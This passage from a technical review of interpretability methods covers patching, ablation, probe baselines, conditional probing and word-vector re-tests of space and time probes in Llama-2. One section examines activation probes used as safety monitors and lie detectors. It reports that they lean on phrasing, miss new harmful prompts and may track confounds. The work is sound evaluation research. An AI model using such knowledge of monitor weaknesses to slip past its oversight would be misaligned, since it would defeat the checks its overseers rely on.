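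Activation patching tests the other claims by moving activations between two runs of the model. Take the prompts "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible", each followed by a question about the reviewer's opinion. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations. During the second run, one activation, at a chosen layer and token, is replaced by the saved one, and the remaining layers run as usual. Suppose the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" is 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and 2.5 after patching. The patch has then recovered

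(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

or 75% of the difference, so the patched activation contained something the model uses to answer.

The result of a patching sweep depends on what is patched. Replacing the residual stream at every token recovers 100% of the effect at any layer, because the later layers have no other input. Patching the residual stream at a single token tests whether the information is located there at that layer. Testing where the information is formed requires patching only what one block adds to the residual stream.

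Ablation removes information instead of exchanging it. If a unit vector d is the direction of a property, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Ablating the direction d = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Tigges and colleagues used this kind of ablation to test whether the model relied on the sentiment information at the commas in film reviews.

### A range of layers instead of one best layer

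Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, applies ablation to the peaks of layer curves. The paper argues that a network forms a concept over a range of layers, and that reporting only the best layer hides this. Henry tested 35 models on seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and causation, using 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each. At every layer, the separation between the two classes A and B is

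S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½(v_A + v_B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the two classes, and v_A and v_B are the total variances within them. Separation has no upper limit, so it can keep changing after a probe has reached 100%. Leung notes that his plateau at 1.000 can't show such changes. But a few dimensions with very high variance can dominate v_A and v_B, so two layers with the same S may not be equally easy to probe.

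Many of the curves had more than one peak. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, separation for credibility had a peak at layer 9 and a much higher one at layer 45. Henry divides each curve at the low points between its peaks and finds an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model. This number depends on the detection settings, and the procedure assigns every layer to some region. For causation in GPT-2 XL, the single region covers the entire network, so it does little to localise the concept.

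The direction that separates the classes at an early peak had an average cosine of only 0.12 to 0.41 with the direction at a late peak, depending on the concept, so the two peaks may reflect different information about the same texts. In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry adds that separation can peak while the concept's direction is still changing from layer to layer.

The early peak may reflect individual words and the late one their combination. Henry tested this by comparing both directions with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The cosines were about 0.02 at both peaks, with no significant difference. This suggests that the early direction doesn't point at particular word embeddings, but it could still reflect individual words, since the first block may re-encode them in new directions. Henry's sweep alone also can't settle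 the question, because its layer 0 is the output of the first block and the embeddings are left out.

The positions of the peaks were also fragile. The first version of the paper reported that concepts peak in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. Henry could not reproduce this for the second version, where the correlation was 0.05, or 0.43 when Henry measured a concept's depth at its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring region. None of the seven predictions Henry published in advance was confirmed.

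Causal tests such as ablation also need care. For the order of events in time, separation in Pythia-1.4B peaked at layers 4 and 12. Removing the concept's direction reduced separation by 46.5% at layer 4 and 77.5% at layer 12. But the direction is defined as the difference between the class averages, so removing it makes that difference zero at the ablated layer. As Henry acknowledges, only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. Comparisons between peaks and other layers are also partly circular, because a peak is by definition a layer with high separation.

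In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, ablation worked about equally well in the middle of a region and at any later layer, although Henry had predicted that it would work best in the middle. The concept's direction persisted after the region where it had formed, so an effective ablation at layer 20 doesn't show that the network forms the concept there.

A test on the models' next-token predictions avoids the circularity. Removing a concept's direction had an effect specific to that direction in 27 of 28 models, which suggests the models use it. But removing it at a peak had no more effect than removing it at a matched comparison layer, so the peak of the curve did not indicate where the direction matters most for the model's output.

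Ablation can also miss information that patching recovers. In the two Gemma 2 models, removing one direction at the peak reduced separation by an average of 0.367, compared with 0.503 across all models. Patching, which doesn't require the researcher to estimate a direction, recovered the concept almost completely. Henry attributes this to these models spreading the concept over several directions, so removing one leaves the others in place.

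## Which baselines separate the input's words from the network's computation?

A baseline repeats a probe experiment but changes either the labels, the vectors or the network that produced the vectors. Each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score, so running only one leaves the other explanations untested. The table lists five common baselines, and each entry applies when the original probe clearly beats that baseline.

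| Baseline | How to build it | Explanation excluded | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random across examples and retrain the probe | The procedure gives high scores whatever the labels | The words alone predict the label |
| Control task | Give each word type a random label and retrain the probe | The probe has only memorised an arbitrary label for each word | The embedding table already groups words by the property |
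| Input mean | Train the same probe on each text's averaged layer-0 embeddings | A weighted word list is enough | A simple combination of words is enough, such as "not" with an adjective |
| Static word embeddings | Train the same probe on word2vec or GloVe vectors | Those vectors already contain the property | The model's own embedding table contains it |
| Untrained network | Replace trained weights with random ones and train the probe on the resulting activations | The architecture and the probe are enough without training | Training improved only the embedding table |

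### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out examples at every layer, including layer 0, because the labels have no connection with the texts. If it scores higher, something in the procedure is producing the accuracy. For example, if 80% of the examples are positive, a probe can reach 80% accuracy on real or shuffled labels by always answering "positive".

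The shuffled score is about the same at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the whole accuracy curve without changing its shape. The result can't show whether layer 8 contains anything that layer 0 lacks. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much scores vary by chance, which matters most when the researcher has searched for the best layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomise the labels by word instead of by example. Their real task is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they draw a random tag C(v) for each word type v and use it for every occurrence of that word:

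y_i = C(x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th word of the sentence and y_i is its label. If "dog" is randomly assigned the preposition tag, "preposition" is the correct answer for "dog" in every sentence. Each tag is drawn with a probability that matches its frequency among the real tags.

Unlike shuffled labels, these labels have a pattern that carries over to new sentences, because the same words appear there. But the probe has to learn each word separately, and it can only guess at words that were missing from the training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

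selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means that the probe could not have matched its real accuracy by memorising arbitrary labels, but that accuracy may still come from the embedding table. Noun embeddings tend to lie near each other, which helps a linear probe predict the real part-of-speech tags and hurts it on random tags that ignore this grouping. Selectivity can therefore be high at layer 0, before the network has computed anything.

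### ELMo's two layers and an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang applied this test to ELMo, which has two layers above its input layer, using 39,832 training sentences from a standard parsed corpus. They also included a baseline, Proj0, which passes ELMo's trained word embeddings through a network of the same kind with random weights. The control accuracies for Proj0 and layer 2 are calculated from the other two columns.

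| Representation | Linear probe: real tags | Linear probe: control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2. But they also score 6.0 points higher from layer 1 on the control task, where the only useful information is the word's identity. Most words usually have the same tag each time they appear, so a layer that makes words easier to identify also makes tags easier to predict, even if it contains no more information about how each word is used in its sentence.

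Suppose 90% of the words in a text have their usual tag and the other 10% need context, such as "record" used as a verb. A probe that correctly tags 99.5% of the first group and 76.5% of the second has an overall accuracy of 97.2%. One that correctly tags 98% and 84% has an overall accuracy of 96.6%. The figures for each group are invented, but the overall accuracies match the two ELMo results. The second probe has the lower overall accuracy even though it does better on the words that need context.

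Higher selectivity doesn't prove that this happened. Layer 2 has lower accuracy on the real tags, so its 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes from its lower accuracy on the control task. A layer that lost information about word identity and gained nothing else would also become more selective if its accuracy fell less on the real tags than on the control task. Hewitt and Liang present their explanation as an alternative hypothesis.

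With a linear probe, Proj0 is only 0.3 points less accurate than ELMo's second layer. With a small neural network as the probe, it is slightly more accurate, at 97.1 compared with 97.0. Accuracy therefore shows almost no benefit from training the second layer. However, Proj0 scores 10.5 points higher on the control task with the linear probe, so its probe may be relying more on word identity.

Training mattered more in a second task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe was 79.9% accurate on Proj0, 89.7% on layer 1 and 84.5% on layer 2. With this probe, layer 1 was slightly more selective than layer 2 (6.7 compared with 6.2), although the paper describes layer 2 as more selective for both tasks and all probes.

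Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings. When Hewitt and Liang limited the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which restricts the probe to ten combinations of the input values, selectivity on layer 1 rose from 26.0 to 33.0, while accuracy on the real tags fell only from 97.2 to 97.0. Changing this setting had a larger effect on selectivity than moving from layer 1 to layer 2. With a neural network of 1,000 hidden units as the probe, selectivity on layer 1 was 4.5. Selectivities from different papers are comparable only if the probes and the amount of training data match.

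An untrained network does well because its random weights still turn different words into different vectors and mix in some information about their neighbours, and the probe can learn the task from those vectors. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which trained networks clearly beat untrained ones only when the probe had fewer training examples, and so fewer chances to memorise words. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the inner workings of language models, recall that many probing methods, when not carefully designed, seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations.

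### Control tasks on a randomly reset GPT-2

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, replacing all the model's weights with random ones should not change that accuracy.

They compared three methods: logistic regression on the last layer, a small neural network on a learned mixture of layers, and prompting. For prompting, they trained 200 vectors to place before the input, and the model then predicted the tag as the next token. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

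| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the neural network and 67 for prompting, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two baselines also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model (19.80), which would make it the method most prone to memorising. On the random model, however, its accuracy on the real tags is barely above the 12.58% achieved by always choosing the most common tag, so it learns the least by itself.

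This objection applies to using selectivity to grade probes. It is weaker against the ELMo comparison, which uses the same probe for both layers, and Hewitt and Liang interpret the difference in control accuracy as a difference in how easy words are to identify.

An "untrained network" baseline can keep the trained word embeddings or randomise them too. Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word embeddings, randomises only what comes after them, and reached 96.3% on real tags. The GPT-2 experiment also randomised the embedding table, and no method exceeded 48%. The models, data and probe training also differ, so the embeddings may not account for all of that gap. But if a probe does better on a trained network than on a fully random one, it may be benefiting only from the trained embedding table. Keeping the trained table and randomising the blocks comes closer to measuring what the trained blocks add.

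### Baselines made from the words alone

The input mean is the layer-0 point of a mean-pooled sweep, so researchers who read the last token need to compute it separately. If a probe on the input mean scores as well as a probe on a later layer, the later layer's score is not evidence that the network computed the property. If the input mean scores lower, the label may still depend on a simple combination of words, as in Leung's negation prompts.

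An n-gram classifier can test for such combinations. It counts sequences of up to n neighbouring words or characters in the text and uses no embeddings. A version that counts pairs of words can give "not terrible" a positive score and so solve Leung's negation task, as long as the test phrases also occur in training. But it has no score for "glorious" if that word didn't occur in training, whereas a probe on layer-0 embeddings can classify it by its embedding's similarity to those of words that did. The two baselines therefore detect different shortcuts. Many researchers use TF-IDF, a variant of word counting that gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts.

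Probing static word embeddings tests whether the property can be read without a language model. *Seeing What Tastes Good*, a 2025 study of how well models encode the attributes of everyday concepts, trained the same type of linear probe on Gemma activations and on GloVe and FastText vectors. The static vectors were 300-dimensional and trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. FastText also builds a word's vector from the character sequences inside it. Code published with *World Properties without World Models* runs a static baseline on any labelled set of words or phrases.

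Static embeddings such as GloVe usually cover whole words and numbers, so they may reveal a shortcut that tokenization hides at layer 0. But they differ from the model's own embedding table in vocabulary, vector length and training text. Measuring the contribution of the first 20 blocks therefore requires the model's own layer 0 as the baseline. If GloVe scores 0.6 and layer 20 scores 0.8, the difference of 0.2 also reflects the differences between the two embedding tables.

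Static baselines also work for similarity measures. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) used CKA to compare how different language models arrange the same concepts at each depth. It plotted the models' agreement with each other alongside their agreement with word2vec and GloVe, and added a run in which the concepts appeared in scrambled contexts.

The same approach works for inputs other than text. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent traps them. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) describes a baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a published linear probe on the model's activations reached 74%. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty"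 from the current player's point of view, a linear probe reaches 99% and the baseline 81%. Only the second result shows that the activations linearly encode the effects of the colour changes.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy can hide what the network adds. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe on layer-0 embeddings gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. A second, invented representation contains only the tags that differ from a word's usual one, and a probe on it gets 25% right. Subtracting gives −50 points, but a probe that receives both vectors gets every word right, so the second representation adds 25 points to the first.

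Conditional probing measures this second quantity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, express it as a reduction in uncertainty. They first fix a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a representation R, is the average loss of the best probe f in that family:

H(Y|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y|r)

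Here f(y|r) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that can only guess between two equally common labels leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and one that is always right and certain leaves none. If B is the baseline, here the layer-0 embedding, the information that R adds to it is

H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, R)

To estimate it, researchers train one probe on B and another on B and R concatenated. They then subtract the second probe's held-out loss from the first's. The first probe can receive zeros in place of R so that both inputs are the same size.

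Ordinary subtraction compares the probes on B and R separately, giving H(Y|B) − H(Y|R). The two measures are related by

H(Y|B) − H(Y|R) = [H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, R)] − [H(Y|R) − H(Y|B, R)]

The first bracket is what the later layer adds to layer 0. The second is what layer 0 would add to the later layer, which is what the later layer has lost. Ordinary subtraction could therefore give zero because the later layer added nothing, or because it lost as much as it gained.

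The fixed family of probes matters because a network can't create information that its input lacks. In Leung's negation prompts, the averaged layer-0 vector already determines the label, so later layers add 0 bits for an unrestricted probe. With linear probes, layer 0 leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and layer 8 can remove nearly all of it. This gain of almost 1 bit measures how much easier the network has made it to read the label with a linear probe.

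Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
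| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on layer 0 reduces layer 1's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so part of that lead came from information already in the embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In theory, the conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe with both vectors can ignore one of them. But in the sentiment row, layer 1's conditional value is lower by 0.01 bits, an error that is not negligible beside the remaining 0.02-bit lead for parts of speech.

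In RoBERTa, a 12-block relative of BERT, subtracting the layer-0 baseline score from each layer's score suggested that later layers lose part-of-speech information. Conditional probing showed that the information already present at layer 0 fades, but the information layer 0 lacks remains readable much deeper into the network. Conditioning also made the layers' results more alike for grammatical relations, but it didn't change the trends for names and sentiment. The sentiment probe averages the word vectors, so its layer-0 baseline is the average of the input embeddings.

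A positive conditional result doesn't guarantee that a probe could read the property from the later layer alone. In a transformer whose residual stream is a plain sum, a linear probe with access to both layers can subtract the embedding:

w · h_L − w · h_0 = w · (b_1 + … + b_L)

A probe trained on h_L − h_0, where h_0 is the layer-0 embedding, reads only what the blocks have added. If differences between word embeddings hide a weak signal in h_L, this subtraction makes the signal readable. Concatenating h_0 and h_L gives the probe twice as many weights to fit, which makes overfitting more likely with only a few hundred examples.

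The size of the gain is also hard to compare between datasets, because the largest possible gain can differ. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data with less information about the target. With linear probes, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain was about the same share of the maximum in both cases, so the drop doesn't show that the representation was worse.

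### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani's tests on 25 models fit the RoBERTa result. A word's base form becomes harder to read with depth, while its inflection stays readable throughout. In Turkish, base-form accuracy fell especially far, from 0.95 to 0.25. They also ran control tasks that gave each word form a random label. Selectivity was close to zero for the base form at every depth and about 0.4–0.6 for inflection.

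The near-zero selectivity is largely due to the task. A probe can get from "walked" to "walk" by looking up one answer per word form, which is also what the control task requires, so the two accuracies tend to rise and fall together. Inflection is different because thousands of words share the label "past tense", so the probe can learn a general rule.

That positive selectivity doesn't show that the network computes inflection from context, since a probe could learn the rule from the embeddings alone. In the two models whose training Li and Subramani followed, inflection was already easy to decode at the earliest saved checkpoints. They also warn that the results for base forms and inflections may differ partly because base forms are harder to predict, since there are far more of them and many are rare.

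### Probes for harmful content and truth

Researchers have proposed probes as safety monitors that detect harmful requests or lies from a model's activations. Word-based baselines matter here because harmful and harmless examples often come from different datasets, with different vocabulary and phrasing.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the vector at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine simple counts of words and word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The table shows the probes' results at different depths on the same datasets and on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts absent from the training data.

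| Model | First layer, same data | Last layer, same data | First layer, AdvBench | Middle layer, AdvBench | Last layer, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2 | 99.6 | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1 | 99.6 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

The first layer here is the one after the embeddings, so the last token's representation probably already contains information from earlier words. Wang and colleagues conclude that all layers fail in similar ways. However, probes on the middle and last layers detect 8 to 18 percentage points more of the new harmful prompts than probes on the first layer, so later layers may add some information that transfers to new prompts, though far too little for a usable monitor.

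The word-count result shows that a probe could succeed from wording alone. To test whether their probes did, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested, so the probes were relying heavily on phrasing. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each dataset tested, so the probes failed because of what they learned from their training data.

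How well a TF-IDF classifier does depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier did worse on sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" mislead it. Its toxicity score rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline trained on too few examples can make a probe look better than it is.

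In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than a probe when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. The probe is therefore unlikely to have relied only on words from the training set. But TF-IDF can't use words that are missing from its training data, so a probe on layer-0 embeddings might have come closer to the original probe's performance.

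Queries with misleading wording provide a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict what capabilities a user's query requires. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all parts of the answer right 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for text baselines. On 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, the probe scored 60% and the baselines 36% to 39%. The larger gap is evidence that the probe uses information those baselines can't detect, although its 34-point drop suggests that it also relies on wording.

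Garg computed n-gram baselines for the true and false statements in Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study. The baselines were near chance on most of the datasets but reached 97% to 99% on two that compare numbers, so a truthfulness probe's high score on those two shows little about the network's computation. Garg considers transfer between datasets more informative. Probes trained on the number comparisons reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the baseline scored 49%.

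That is a large gap, but the baseline had almost no chance of success because an n-gram classifier trained on statements about numbers has hardly any useful scores for Spanish words. An input-mean probe would be a stronger test, since it could in principle transfer a pattern in the embeddings from one dataset to the other.

Garg reached a less favourable result for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The published probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and n-gram classifiers on the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. Garg notes that the scores therefore can't show whether the model represents these attributes of its users.

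A truth probe that uses more than individual words may still have learned something simpler than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separated two directions in the activations. The first distinguishes true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The second also works for plain statements but reverses for negated ones. At layer 7, the second direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the first only about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. The second direction could be detecting only that "Paris" and "France" belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

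Word baselines also can't detect a confound that the network computes. True answers are often more likely than false ones, so a probe that tracks how likely a text is can be mistaken for a truth probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separated truth from likelihood by instructing models to play characters who give false answers, which makes the true answer less likely. A probe trained on examples where the instructions conflicted with the truth had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the models' own replies. It was the only probe that stayed at or above 0.90 in all three models and both test conditions. The researchers interpret this as support for the hypothesis that some earlier lie detectors track such confounds.

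## What remained of published findings when word vectors took the same tests?

Static word vectors reproduce a large part of the probe results behind four well-known claims about language models. Elan Barenholtz showed this in *World Properties without World Models* by repeating published tests with averaged GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors in place of the models' activations. *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, made the claims about place and time. *The Pain Axis*, by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), reported a direction for pain in the activations of 25 open models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported representations of emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did better than the word vectors on place, time and pain. All three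 studies also changed activations and observed effects on the output, which cannot be tested with word vectors.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with US places, New York places, artworks and news headlines. Their linear probes read the last token of each name, and their score for the predicted coordinates or dates was

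R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose three places have latitudes of 10, 30 and 50, and the probe predicts 20, 30 and 40. Its squared errors add to 200, while guessing the average of 30 every time would give 800, so R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

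In the three Llama-2 models, probes at 60% of the network's depth predicted the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, and the year a historical figure died with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. R² was much lower for places within New York, at 0.22 to 0.36. The scores rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Using more flexible probes or asking for the coordinates in the prompt did little to improve them.

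Gurnee and Tegmark also noted that if the activations contain a separate direction for each country, the probe could assign each country its average latitude. The resulting map would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model would encode only which country each place is in. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model itself encodes the geometry. When they left out centuries instead, the error rose only from 0.129 to 0.133.

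They also intervened on single neurons in Llama-2-7B. Fixing a "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in contexts such as a sentence about the continent's highest mountain. So the model uses these neurons. But zeroing a neuron that only encodes whether something is in Europe would have the same effect, so the second result doesn't show whether the model has a map or just a list of which places belong to which regions.

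### How much the names already contain

The published curves start at layer 1, so they don't show how much the probes could recover from the embeddings. Barenholtz also probed layer 0, using the same names and the same train/test split. The table gives R² on the test items. Layer 24 did best on a validation set.

| Representation | Items scored | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
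| GloVe, averaged over the name | Names covered by GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | Names covered by GloVe | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, input mean | Names covered by GloVe | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, last token | Names covered by GloVe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | Names with an entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, last token | Names with an entity vector | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

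A single token's embedding explains about half the variance in the coordinates, perhaps partly because of the dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so a name ending in "station" is a clue to the location. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" to keep the state out of the last token. This removes the state from the layer-0 probe's input, but the input mean still includes "Iowa".

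For historical figures, the input mean does much better than the last token, which is often only a piece of a surname. Averaging the whole name at the input accounts for 0.21 of the 0.47 rise between layer 0 and layer 24, almost half of the apparent gain. For latitude, it accounts for only 0.04 of a 0.39 rise, so most of what Llama-2 adds for places goes beyond a weighted list of the tokens in the name.

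The clues to location in word vectors can be quite indirect. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western names to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern names were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". The correlation between a single word's similarity to the place names and one of their coordinates was as high as 0.45.

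### The right country or the right place within it

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2 beats word vectors mostly by sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than that of any model in the comparison.

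To measure the finer detail, Barenholtz subtracted each country's or century's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A probe that captured only the country or century would get 0. In Llama-2, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. The corresponding GloVe correlations were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05.

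These low numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a real but imprecise map would give. Suppose a probe's predictions are equally blurred everywhere, with errors unrelated to borders between countries or centuries. If the true values have variance 1, each prediction of a least-squares probe is then about R² times the true value plus random error with variance R²(1 − R²). When a share w of the true variance lies within groups, the correlation within groups is

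r = √( wR² / (wR² + 1 − R²) )

For centuries, w is only 0.004, and for latitude within countries it is 0.04. The table compares this prediction with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Target and representation | R² | r expected from even blurring | r measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Year of death, Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
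| Latitude, GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Latitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Latitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For year of death, the measured correlations are what a blurred timeline would produce, so they are not evidence against one. We shouldn't expect a probe with a median error of 95 years, like Llama-2's, to order people who died within the same hundred years. But GloVe fits the formula equally well, so the test shows only that Llama-2's timeline is sharper than GloVe's, not that it is different in kind.

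All three representations order places within countries by latitude less well than an evenly blurred map would. This suggests that the probes identify the country better than the position inside it, which supports Barenholtz's interpretation.

Llama-2's activations nevertheless contain more detail than the first probe used. Barenholtz removed everything from them that country membership could linearly predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. It ordered places within countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the first probe. Using this information would have barely reduced the first probe's error, because position within countries makes up only about 4% of the variance it was trained to predict. For the same reason, the new probe's R² of 0.01 is a poor measure of how much detail remains, as even perfect ordering within countries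 could add only about 0.04.

When Barenholtz also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Averaged word vectors therefore contain some, but not most, of Llama-2's finer information about places. That finer information could still be membership in smaller regions, such as states or provinces, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark had left open. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so almost all of the slight ordering came from information that word vectors also contain.

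### Leaving out continents and periods

If a model has a map, a probe trained on some regions might be able to place others. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This was a harder test than leaving out single countries. A probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples at those longitudes, so it has to extrapolate, and the median error there was about 150 degrees.

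The language models had an advantage over the word vectors when whole periods were left out. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and again left out one at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.16 for word2vec. When the left-out group was people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, compared with 183 for GloVe. With a random split of the same data, Llama-2's median error over all periods was 101 years, so it placed people from the left-out period about as accurately as it placed people overall in the random split.

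If Llama-2 represented each century with an unrelated label, the probe could not have dated people from centuries left out of its training. The model's activations must therefore at least be similar for people from neighbouring periods. That similarity could reflect a timeline in the sense that Gurnee and Tegmark intend, or richer word associations, since neighbouring periods also share vocabulary. The probes did poorly on the earliest and latest periods, where they had to extrapolate.

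### Vectors for entities instead of words

Averaging the word vectors in a name gives two towns called Springfield the same vector, and it treats "Carl Sagan" as a mixture of everyone called Carl and everyone called Sagan. Some of Llama-2's advantage may therefore come from identifying which person or place a name refers to. To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures.

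On those items, the entity vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, while averages of Wikipedia2Vec's own word vectors reached only 0.61 and 0.66. The entity vectors' average R² for coordinates matched Pythia-2.8B's. For year of death, they scored 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's 0.82.

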